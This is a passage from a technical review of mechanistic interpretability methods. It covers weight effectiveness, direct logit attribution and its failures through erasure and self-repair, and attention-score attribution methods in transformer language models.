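$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2 \, \mathbb{E}\big[a_s^2 \, p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

Like Knittel and Pfister's score, this is a squared weight times a statistic that a program can collect in one pass over the data. The new factor is $p_j(1-p_j)$, which is small if the token is very unlikely or almost certain. If a weight adds 1 to a logit whose token has a probability of 0.5, its effectiveness on that input is 0.125 nats. If the token has a probability of 0.001, the effectiveness is about 0.0005 nats.

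Effectiveness doesn't show whether a weight improves the predictions. Turner and colleagues therefore also measure helpfulness, the average increase in the loss when they remove the weight. For a weight that leads to the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-a_s w})\big) + a_s w \, \mathbf{1}(j = y)\big]$$

where $y$ is the correct next token. Suppose again that a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token whose probability is 0.5. If the token is correct, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.62 nats. If it is wrong, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.38. Across many such inputs, the weight helps if the token is correct more than 38% of the time.

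Most weights help on some inputs and hurt on others, so even finding the sign of a weight's helpfulness takes a lot of data. Calculating helpfulness also takes a lot of compute for weights that lead to features or attention scores. Turner and colleagues calculated effectiveness for all 331 million weights over 537 million tokens, but measured helpfulness only for selected examples and random samples.

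### Large weights that do harm

For example, the model has to finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE with "E" after the token "IN". The largest weight that leads directly from "IN" to a logit leads to the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight has any effect, it raises the probability of a wrong token, so its helpfulness on that data must be negative.

The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model make "utions" very unlikely in these contexts. When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, both of which are plausible after "IN" in a capitalised word.

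Large weights are sometimes helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights led to parts of Chinese characters. For a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights led to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moved these weights down, but some harmful weights remained among the more effective ones.

The newline feature shows how large weights can hide inhibition. Its largest positive inputs come from positions, but its two inputs from position nearly cancel, and their combined contribution is at most about 30% of what the feature needs to fire. The direct weight from the newline token is small. The feature fires mainly because attention brings in information from earlier code, such as the word "public". Attention brings in similar amounts when the current token is another kind of whitespace, but those tokens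 have large negative weights to the feature, which usually keep it from firing. Effectiveness and helpfulness both rank these negative weights near the top, along with the newline weight. ERA would score the negative weights low because the feature rarely fires on those tokens.

### What this means for relevance scores

A term can have a large effect on its target but little effect on the output. If the target is the logit for "utions", a relevance score should rank "IN" highly, because "IN" raises that logit a lot. But the score doesn't show that "utions" was too unlikely for the increase to matter. If the target is a neuron, the effect on the output also depends on whether the change in pre-activation changes the neuron's activation, and whether the neuron changes some logits more than others.

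A term can also make the output worse. Dunefsky and colleagues may have found an example in a task where GPT-2 Small completes a range of years. They ranked a transcoder's features by the variance of their activations, set all but the top-ranked ones to zero, and measured how well the model did the task. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply. The feature raised the logits of all the years by similar amounts, so it did little to separate later years from earlier ones. It may be a flaw in the transcoder rather than something the original model uses.

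Interference can still matter when explaining a single neuron, because leaving out these connections would make a prediction of the neuron's pre-activation less accurate. Olah and colleagues also mention a hypothesis that interference helps cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. They suspect that alignment researchers can mostly ignore interference, but say they are not fully convinced.

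### How many weights matter

Turner and colleagues removed weights from their model in order of effectiveness, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Weights removed | Weights left, in millions | Increase in loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.0107 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.0702 |

An increase in loss of 0.0107 nats raises perplexity by about 1%, and one of 0.0702 nats by about 7%. For comparison, the full model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of assigning every token equal probability. Removing weights in order of size did much more damage. But even the most effective 1% of weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, were too few to preserve its performance.

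The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight of each type was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

In a larger random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful on average, although many of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. In total, the helpful weights helped about 13 times as much as the harmful ones hurt.

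These proportions may not hold for other models, because the model was tiny and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Olah and colleagues found that interference weights in their toy networks became more structured with longer training. Turner and colleagues measured helpfulness by removing one weight at a time, and these individual effects may not sum to the effect of removing many weights together.

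### A sharper score or a better basis

Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would make the model much simpler. Their measure of effectiveness gave results similar to a version of expected attribution. They also argue that if tens of percent of the weights are helpful, no score can reduce the model to a small set of weights without losing some that help. They think the obstacle is the basis, meaning the set of units used to describe the model.

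For example, suppose each of 1,000 tokens that end a word makes each of 1,000 tokens that begin a word more likely. Describing this token by token takes a million weights. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", the description needs 1,000 weights into the first unit, one between the units and 1,000 out of the second, or 2,001 in total. Ranking the original million weights would not reveal this simpler description.

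The case against sharper scores depends on how much performance loss is acceptable. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights would be enough to keep 90% of the total helpfulness, but keeping 99% would take 13.6%. The smaller set would contain about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as the original model has parameters. Finding that set would require knowing the helpfulness of every weight, and the estimate assumes that the effects are additive.

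*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) provides some evidence that a better score can help. It tests a score learned through training on a network closely modelled on the more complicated one from Olah and colleagues. Keeping only the weights that this score ranked highest gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, so the score had identified harmful interference. However, a gradient-based method was best at finding the connections that the designers had built into the task. The best score therefore depends on whether one wants to recover the intended connections or reduce the loss. This was a toy network whose features were already known, so the test is weak evidence about models where researchers first have to find a good basis.

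One way to look for a better basis is to divide the weights into parts. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, for example, looks for components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input. Olah and colleagues question whether the weights for different functions add up in this way. Suppose a network must double two features stored as opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each function contributed its own weight of 2, the total would be 4, which is wrong for both features. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition has recovered the correct components in toy networks with superposition, but according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, researchers have not yet tested whether it can separate intended connections from a known amount of interference.

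## Direct logit attribution compared with relevance scores

Direct logit attribution (DLA) splits a logit into each component's direct contribution. It uses the same decomposition as the variance-based score, but the target is a logit instead of a neuron. This decomposition is exact for the last step of the computation. However, DLA leaves out the effects a component has through later components, and it counts a component's output in full even if later components cancel it.

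### From a neuron to a logit

A logit is a dot product with the normalised stream, just like a neuron's pre-activation. To get its formula, replace the neuron's input weights with the token's unembedding vector $U_t$, and take $Z$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the final normalisation. With $\tilde{U}_t = U_t \odot \gamma$, the logit of token $t$ is

$$\ell_t = \frac{\sum_s c_s \langle \tilde{U}_t, u_s \rangle}{Z} + \langle U_t, \beta \rangle$$

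The DLA score of component $s$ is its term in the sum, $c_s \langle \tilde{U}_t, u_s \rangle / Z$. The sum includes only what components write at the position where the model predicts the next token. A neuron at an earlier position has no term, because its output can reach this position only through an attention head.

DLA grew out of the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the stream after a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. This shows which tokens would have the highest logits if the model stopped there. If $Z$ were the same at every layer, the change in a token's logit from one layer to the next would equal the total DLA score of everything written to the stream in between.

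In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) apply the unembedding matrix to a single layer's output, using the $Z$ of the final stream. They show that if a researcher sets one component's output to zero and keeps $Z$ and every other component's output at their original values, the logit falls by exactly that component's DLA score. If the researcher instead replaces the component's output with its output from another prompt, the logit falls by the difference between the two DLA scores.

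### Logit differences and centring

A neuron that adds 5 to every logit has a DLA score of 5 for each token, even though this shift doesn't change the prediction. McGrath and colleagues remove such shifts by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary from each logit. This is equivalent to subtracting the average unembedding vector from each token's unembedding vector $U_t$, and it gives the neuron a score of 0.

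Another solution is to explain the difference between two logits by replacing $U_t$ with the difference between their unembedding vectors. Wang and colleagues did this in their 2022 study of the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. In one example of the task, "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", the correct next word is "Evelyn". Suppose one head adds 4 to the logits of both names, and another adds 2 to "Evelyn" and subtracts 1 from "Lee". Their scores for the difference are 0 and 3. The first head may help explain why the model predicts a name, but not why it predicts "Evelyn" rather than "Lee".

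The comparison token determines what the scores measure. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* gives the example "A report about the Impressionists has", where GPT-2 Small's logit for "has" is 3.1 higher than for "have". Comparing these two tokens isolates the choice between singular and plural. Comparing "has" with "the" would also credit components that raise the logits of verbs in general.

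### Point by point

| | DLA | Variance-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A logit, or a difference between logits | The pre-activation of a neuron |
| Quantity | Contribution measured from zero | Variance of the contribution |
| Sign | Kept | Lost |
| Inputs | One prompt, though researchers often average over several | A dataset |
| Activation data | Every component's activation on the prompt | One variance per component and target layer |
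| Constant terms | Count in full | Score zero if $Z$ is constant |
| Meaning of a zero | No direct contribution on this prompt | No variation in the direct contribution across the dataset |

Most of these differences are choices that a researcher could reverse. One could compute the variance of a component's contribution to a logit, and Neo and colleagues computed signed contributions to a neuron on single texts. The important difference is the target, which for DLA is a logit. Logits are the end of the computation, so no later component can undo a contribution to them. But most components are many layers before the end, and their DLA scores don't include the effects of their output on the layers in between.

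A DLA score can be zero because the component was inactive on this prompt, because its output vector is perpendicular to the token's unembedding vector, or because it contributed equally to the logits of the two tokens being compared. In all three cases the component may still matter. For example, a later neuron may have fired only because an earlier neuron that would have suppressed it was inactive.

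### When the direct effect is zero

The four-input example shows how much a DLA score can differ from the effect of removing a component. Suppose the output vector of the target neuron, T, has an alignment of 3 with some logit. The output vectors of A, B, C and D have an alignment of 0 with this logit, and nothing else writes to it. On input 4, T's activation is 2, so the logit is 6.

| Component set to zero | DLA score on input 4 | Change in the logit |
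|---|---|---|
| Target neuron T | 6 | −6 |
| Neuron A | 0 | −6 |
| Token embedding B | 0 | −6 |
| Attention dimension C | 0 | −3 |
| Attention dimension D | 0 | 3 |

Without A, T's pre-activation falls from 2 to −2, so T writes nothing and the logit falls by 6. The same happens without B. The DLA scores add up to the logit, but the changes from removing each component add up to −18, three times the size of the logit, because the logit depends on several components at once.

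The variance-based score for T is 3 for A and 0 for B. DLA shows that the logit comes from T, and the variance-based score complements this by showing which inputs make T vary.

In *Direct logit attribution*, Wendler (2024) writes the logits, leaving out normalisation, as $W_U a + W_U R(a)$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, $a$ is a head's output and $R(a)$ is what the subsequent computation adds. He calls the two terms the direct and indirect effects. The second term also contains what the rest of the model would have written without the head. To isolate the effect of removing the head, we subtract that part, which leaves $W_U (R(a) - R(0))$.

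McGrath and colleagues found the same gap in a real model, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Removing early layers greatly changed the predicted token's logit, but those layers had almost no direct effect on it.

### Components that erase earlier output

A later component can read what an earlier one wrote and add its negative to the stream. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, call this erasure. They studied GELU-4L, a transformer with four layers and a 512-dimensional stream. To track how much of a component's output $b$ is still present in a later stream vector $x$, they used the projection ratio

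$$\text{PR}(x, b) = \frac{\langle x, b \rangle}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

It is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if nothing of it remains.

On 300 samples of the training data, the ratio for one head in the first layer rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output and stayed there through the second layer. The ratio dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of that block's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 91% of the first-layer head's output.

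The opposite directions could have been a coincidence, so Janiak and colleagues subtracted the early head's output from the stream that the six heads used to compute their value vectors. The ratio then stayed at 0.91 after the block. Most of the erasure therefore depended on the later heads reading the early head's output.

They then measured how this affects DLA, using the difference between the logits of the model's two most likely next tokens. The early head's scores and the erasure's scores had a correlation of −0.70. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution.

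The early head also writes in a direction that resembles the unembedding vectors of a few tokens, including "bottom" and "Church". The researchers wrote prompts that these tokens complete, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model preferred "bottom" to "top" by 1.07, and according to DLA, the early head raised this difference. But the head's score hardly changed when the researchers replaced its input with any of 300 unrelated texts. The four other heads with the highest scores on these prompts lost much of their contribution under the same treatment.

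The first of two problems is that the head writes nearly the same thing in any context, so a score measured from zero includes a contribution that has nothing to do with the prompt. Subtracting the head's average contribution would correct this, and a variance-based score does so automatically. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, which has a similar effect.

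Measuring from the mean does not fix the other problem, which is erasure. The DLA scores still add up to the right logit because the erasing heads get negative scores, but the early head's score is misleading on its own.

Scores for internal neurons have this problem only if the target comes after the erasure. A neuron in the second layer of GELU-4L receives the early head's output before any of it is erased, so the head's contribution to that neuron is real. A neuron in the fourth layer receives the output and its erasure as separate terms. If both terms vary, both can get high variance-based scores even though they mostly cancel, like C and D in the example.

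Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model, but Patrawala and colleagues found partial erasure between neighbouring layers in five of seven model families. They also tested whether the next layer really responds to the previous one. When they doubled the vector that a layer added to the stream, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and the response was close to linear.

The next layer weakens the previous layer's vector unevenly. In pairs of layers that opposed each other, its response to the strongest directions in that vector clustered around −1, which cancels a direction completely, and 0.5, which reinforces it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this explanation.

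They also found that feedforward blocks do most of the cancelling. The neurons in the next layer therefore receive the vector before they cancel it, so their relevance scores for the previous layer reflect a real input. The difficulty arises for neurons in later layers, which receive both the vector and the output that cancels it.

### How much of a logit cancels

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured cancellation among individual neurons and attention dimensions in 18 models. The contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution. At that ratio, a net contribution of 10 consists of about 80 in favour of the token and 70 against it.

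Cancellation between positive and negative contributions affects how many components seem responsible for a prediction. If one ignores the signs and divides by the total size of all contributions, covering a prediction takes 3,000 to 200,000 components. If one divides by the net contribution instead, it takes dozens. In a model that Oskin trained with GPT-2 Small's architecture, 53 components accounted for 90% of the net contribution.

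The number is smaller partly because positive and negative contributions cancel. The more they cancel, the fewer of the largest ones it takes to match the net. Suppose one component contributes 10, fifty contribute 1 each and fifty contribute −1 each. The net is 10, which the largest component matches by itself, but reaching 90% of the sum of absolute values takes 90 components.

Oskin's ablation test is stronger evidence that a few components can be enough to produce a prediction. In the same model, eight components at the final position could produce the prediction when Oskin set all other neurons and attention dimensions at that position to zero. Eight randomly chosen components did not do so for any of 115 predictions. The test left the other positions intact, so it does not show that eight components perform the whole computation.

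Cancellation is much worse for internal neurons than for logits. About a dozen upstream components were enough to reach 90% of a neuron's net input, but when Oskin ignored the signs, reaching 90% took many thousands. That is roughly a thousand times as many, compared with about twenty times for a logit in the same model.

Oskin measures contributions from zero, so some of the opposing terms may be constant. A variance-based score would leave out the constant terms but still rank many of the varying ones highly. Cancellation may therefore not be specific to DLA, and choosing a target closer to the source may not eliminate it.

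### Components that compensate for a removal

DLA can also disagree with ablation because the rest of the model responds to the removal. McGrath and colleagues expected that removing a layer would usually do more damage than losing its direct effect alone, because removal also disrupts later layers. They tested this on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about Honus Wagner's sport. They replaced each layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the change in the predicted token's logit.

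For most prompts and layers, the layer's direct effect was larger than the effect of removing it. When the researchers removed attention block 18 on some prompts, for example, the contribution of attention block 20 grew and partly compensated. They call this the Hydra effect. Late feedforward blocks, which normally lowered the logit of the predicted token, also lowered it less after the removal. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

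Erasure and compensation can both make removing a component look harmless, but they have different implications for DLA. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a component that normally writes $x = 3$ and a later one that responds to it.

| | Earlier component | Later component | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, normal run | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Erasure, earlier component removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
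| Compensation, normal run | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Compensation, earlier component removed | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The earlier component has a DLA score of 3 in both normal runs, and removing it never changes the logit. With erasure, the ablation result is the better guide, because the component's output never affects the logit. With compensation, the component supplies the whole logit in the normal run, so DLA is the better guide to that run.

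*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* extended these measurements from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect when the head is removed. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many later-layer heads in several model families showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens the model overcompensated, so removing a head that had been raising the logit increased it.

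Normalisation alone can produce this effect. For a head with no components after it, removal changes the logit by

$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{Z}{Z'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{Z}{Z'}\,\Delta D$$

where $Z'$ is the value after the removal, $\ell$ is the original logit and $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $Z/Z'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A small change in $Z$ can offset more than half of the head's contribution because it rescales the whole logit.

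Neurons in the last layer account for some of the remaining compensation when a head is removed. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one late head restored 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. These neurons had often been erasing part of the head's output, and they did so less after the removal. Different neurons compensated on different texts. For a head in a smaller model, Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens.

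### Why models compensate

It is unclear why compensation develops, since training does not normally remove whole heads from a model. McGrath and colleagues found compensation even in a model trained without dropout, a method that switches off random activations during training and had been suggested as an explanation.

*Explorations of Self-Repair* (Rushing and Nanda) offers a speculative explanation. Several heads may be able to perform the same task, and the earliest one to act may signal that the task is done. On the IOI task, the main heads copy the correct name, and backup heads do so mostly when the main heads are missing. The backup heads also began copying the name when the researchers gave them the stream that the main heads normally read, which suggests that both groups respond to the same signal.

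Ahmad and colleagues tested their claim that later neurons counteract the main signal even before any removal. In their true-or-false task, they changed the strength of the main neurons' signal in steps. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation from the matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between them. They modelled the contribution of a later neuron or other direction $r$ as

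$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the direction opposes the main signal and contributes more to the correct answer as the signal weakens. The contribution of a backup that switches on only when the signal disappears would instead stay flat and then rise.

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. The researchers fitted the lines to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the results at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation in each model. On the IOI task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven had negative slopes.

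The evidence supports a standing response in these tasks but does not show that it is the only form of compensation. The law holds only between the two natural activations, and three of the ten IOI heads did not follow it. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, whereas *Explorations of Self-Repair* reports that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect. These figures are not directly comparable, because removing a head often shrinks the residual stream, while replacing an activation with its counterpart from another statement need not.

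Fine-tuning may change the amount of self-repair. According to *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), self-repair of one name-copying head in the IOI circuit grew as the model trained more on that task. The researchers suspect that the number of backup heads grew but say this needs further investigation.

### Compensation and internal targets

Like direct logit attribution, a relevance score for an internal neuron is correct for the normal run but can fail to predict the effect of removing a component. The risk depends on the distance between source and target. If the source is in the attention block just before the target neuron, no other component lies between them, so only a change in $Z$ can compensate. If they are ten layers apart, many components can respond.

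Patrawala and colleagues found signs of compensation in the middle of the network. When they removed a layer's vector from the next layer's input, the next layer's output tended to point in the direction of the missing vector, most clearly in early layers. Later neurons would therefore still receive part of the vector. McGrath and colleagues list compensation for internal features, rather than logits, as an open question.

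*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested how well single ablations identify backup heads in GPT-2 Small. It compared eight known backup heads with the other heads, excluding the three main name-copying heads. Ranking heads by single ablation placed a backup head above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time. Removing the three main heads from the model first raised this to 94%.

Ablation is still useful despite these problems. *Explorations of Self-Repair* points out that compensation is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest. An important component will therefore often stand out even if ablation underestimates its importance, but borderline components are harder to classify.

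### Early layers and the vocabulary

DLA describes each component by the tokens it makes more or less likely, which suits the last layers better than the early ones. Oskin found that a vector written before the second layer keeps about a tenth of its direction by the end of the network, while one written in the last third keeps up to eight tenths. An early component's DLA score still correctly describes the part of its original output that reaches the logit directly, but it is little help in working out what the component is for.

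The logit lens has a more serious version of this problem because it treats an intermediate stream as if it were the final one, although later layers may still transform much of what it contains. The tuned lens, a later method by Belrose and colleagues, trains a separate correction for each layer and applies it before the unembedding matrix.

Scores for internal neurons largely avoid the problem because they use the target's own input weights. Oskin tested this on pairs of components in the middle of the network and found that the unembedding matrix hid the connection between them. He first used that matrix to describe what the earlier component wrote, and the inputs typical of the later component's layer to describe what the later one read. The two descriptions had a correlation of −0.02. When he used the later layer's typical inputs for both, the correlation was 0.28, and the pair beat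 a random control in 76% of cases.

An output vector that clearly points towards certain tokens may still have a different effect. The 81 directions that Ahmad and colleagues studied all promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, but in normal runs some had no measurable effect on the model's answer and others worked against it. Alignment with a logit is therefore no better than alignment with a neuron at showing what a component does in practice.

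### Carrying logit credit further back

DLA attributes the logit only to the components that write directly to it. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* introduces ALTI-Logit, which tries to trace these contributions back to the input tokens. It first divides each attention block's contribution to the logit among the positions the block read from. The residual stream at each position already mixes information from several input tokens, so the method then uses the ALTI shares to divide each position's contribution among those tokens.

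For example, suppose two positions contribute 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". If the word "upon" makes up half of the stream at one position and a quarter at the other, it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

The researchers tested ALTI-Logit on grammatical choices such as "has" or "have", where the subject of the sentence determines the right answer. They checked how highly each method ranked the determining word. ALTI-Logit did better than methods based on gradients or on deleting words from the prompt. Its advantage over a version without the ALTI shares was clearest when the determining word was far from the verb. In using this test, the researchers assumed that the model relies on the same words that determine the answer grammatically. Those words contributed less when the model scored the wrong form higher, which supports the assumption.

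ALTI-Logit has the same weakness as Ferrando and Voita's routes, because the ALTI shares it uses are never negative and do not depend on the logit. Suppose half of the residual stream at a position comes from "upon" and half from "once", and only the half from "once" raises the logit of "time". ALTI-Logit would still give "upon" half of that position's contribution.

ALTI-Logit also does not trace credit through feedforward blocks. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains that, apart from biases, the logit equals the credit of the input tokens plus a separate contribution from each feedforward block at the final position. In the example with T, ALTI-Logit would give a credit of 6 to the feedforward block and none to A, B, C and D, as DLA does.

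A related method, logit prisms, holds the nonlinear parts of the model at their values from the actual run. This makes the logit a linear function of earlier outputs, so it can be split repeatedly into their contributions. In Gemma 2B, the method traces part of the logit for "Paris" through a single attention head to the embedding of "France". Each split uses the direction that matters for the chosen logit, so the contributions, unlike ALTI shares, can be positive or negative.

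Holding a nonlinearity constant makes the credits add up, but a component's credit doesn't always match the effect of removing it. On input 4, T's activation equals its pre-activation, so we can pass credit through T by multiplying each of its inputs by 3. A then gets 12, B gets 9, C gets 3, D gets −3 and T's bias gets −15, for a total of 6. Removing A lowers the logit by only 6, half of A's credit, because T's activation cannot fall below zero.

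## Influence through attention patterns and several layers

A component's contribution covers only the direct effect of its output vector on a target that reads from the residual stream. A component can also influence the target by changing which positions an attention head reads from, or by acting through a chain of other components.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues drew an attribution graph for this prompt with the attention patterns fixed at their actual values. The graph has direct edges from features on the "Sally" token to the "Sally" logit, which show that the model copied the name but not why its attention heads attended to that name instead of another word. The researchers found many prompts where this gap made their graphs "essentially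 useless".

### How an attention score splits

For each pair of positions, a head computes an attention score that helps determine how much one position reads from the other. The head multiplies the normalised stream at the reading position, $x_i$, by a query matrix $W_Q$, and the normalised stream at the other position, $x_j$, by a key matrix $W_K$. The score is the dot product of the two resulting vectors, divided by the square root of their number of entries $d$:

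$$S_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q W_K^\top x_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A softmax then converts the scores for position $i$ into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{S_{ik}}}$$

If the query side stays fixed, it acts like the input weights of a neuron, and the attention score splits into one term for each component that wrote to position $j$. If the key side stays fixed instead, the score splits into one term for each component that wrote to the query's position. But these input weights come from the residual stream at another position, so they change from prompt to prompt, and a component has no single alignment with an attention score.

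If both the query side and the key side can vary, each term belongs to a pair of components. In this invented example, P and Q wrote to the query position, and R and T wrote to the key position.

| | R | T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Q | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With the query fixed, R and T each contribute 1 to the score. If we remove P from the query, R contributes −3 and T contributes 4. The one-sided contributions are correct only for the actual value of the other side, and they don't show how strongly particular pairs interact.

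A head in the last layer of GPT-2 Small has 145 terms on each side, even if we count every earlier head and feedforward block as one term and ignore biases. That makes 21,025 pairs of terms for each pair of positions.

### Pairs of features

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, which they called QK attributions. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer so they could write the stream at any position as a sum of active features, a bias and an error. They then multiplied out the sums for the query and key positions and sorted the pairs by the size of their contributions.

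For the "Sally" prompt, the largest pairs suggest that the heads that copy the name attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. Other heads had already moved information about "Aunt" to the "Sally" token. In these other heads, a query feature for first names matched a key feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr."

To test this explanation, the researchers weakened the aunt-and-uncle features on "Sally", but only where the copying heads used them to compute attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to weaken the features in roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this result. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, so other heads probably compensate for the change, as in the Hydra effect.

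In another example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found "concordance heads", which attend from the color to "banana" when the two match, and "discordance heads", which do so when they don't match. Pairing yellow with banana raises the attention scores of concordance heads and lowers those of discordance heads, while pairing red with banana has the opposite effects. The sign of a "banana" feature's effect on these scores therefore depends on the color it is paired with. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

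The method can also explain one step but not the one before it. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the relevant heads attended to the correct option because of "correct answer" features on its tokens. The researchers could not fully work out how the model had computed those features, because error terms hid the inputs that came from other positions.

An attention score also matters only if the head carries something that affects the target. To measure this, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to an edge between two features in adjacent layers. They call this the head loading:

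$$a_s a_t \left( v_t^\top O_h V_h v_s \right) \alpha^h_{ij}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source feature at position $j$ and the target feature at position $i$, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their vectors, and $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's value and output matrices. The head loadings show which heads matter for an edge, and the QK attributions show why those heads attended where they did.

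The formula requires adjacent layers because, over longer distances, information can pass through several heads in a row. At each layer, it can go through one of the heads or stay in the residual stream. With 12 heads per layer, ten layers give 13^10 possible routes, or about 138 billion, before counting the positions along the way. Using features at every layer avoids this problem, but some influence between them then passes through a feedforward block. That part of an edge is not linear and may apply only to the prompt under study.

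### From attention scores to attention weights

A large contribution to an attention score may have no effect on the attention weight. Suppose a head can read from three positions. Component X adds 5 to the scores of all three, and component Y adds 2 to the first position's score only. The scores are then 7, 5 and 5, and the first position's weight is 0.79. X contributes more than twice as much as Y to the first position's score, but removing X changes the scores to 2, 0 and 0 and leaves the weight at 0.79. Removing Y instead lowers the weight to 0.33.

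Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their attributions cover every position, so a researcher can look for reasons a head didn't attend elsewhere, but the method doesn't identify those reasons automatically.

One solution is to take the derivative of the softmax, as *Layer-wise Target Propagation* does. Let $g_j$ be the amount that the value vector at position $j$ would contribute to a target if it received all the attention. The head's actual contribution is the average of these amounts, weighted by attention. Its rate of change with the score of position $j$ is

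$$\alpha_j \left( g_j - \sum_k \alpha_k g_k \right)$$

Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions with $g$ values of 6 and 2. The average is 4, so the rates of change are 1 for the first position and −1 for the second. If both $g$ values were 6, both rates would be zero, because it would not matter where the head attended.

But a derivative only describes small changes. If the first position already had 99% of the attention, the derivative would be about 0.04, even though moving all the attention to the other position would lower the target by almost 4. The components that made the attention so strong would get low relevance scores.

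### Finding the signals behind one attention weight

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the softmax and the number of pairs. Its method, ACC++, builds on the earlier attention-causal communication (ACC) and explains why a head attended from one chosen position to another.

They use the singular value decomposition to rewrite the product of the query and key matrices:

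$$W_Q W_K^\top = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$$

Each direction $u_k$ on the query side interacts with only one direction $v_k$ on the key side, with strength $\sigma_k$, so there is no need to consider every combination of directions. A candidate signal is what one upstream component writes in one of these directions. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 Small has about 9,000 candidate signals on each side.

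These directions are perpendicular to one another, so no part of the stream counts twice. Hand-picked features may overlap. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into a part for item order, a part for word identity and an unexplained remainder. If the order and identity features overlap, the shared part counts toward whichever one the researcher removes first.

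ACC++ fixes one side of the attention score and searches the other, in three steps:

1. It starts with all of the head's attention scores at zero, which gives every position equal attention, and raises them gradually to their actual values. Along the way, it adds up how much each candidate changes the chosen attention weight. (This technique is called integrated gradients.)
2. It removes candidates in order of their totals, highest first, and recomputes the attention weight after each removal.
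3. It stops when the weight falls below $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of positions the head could read from and $k$ is between 1.5 and 2.5.

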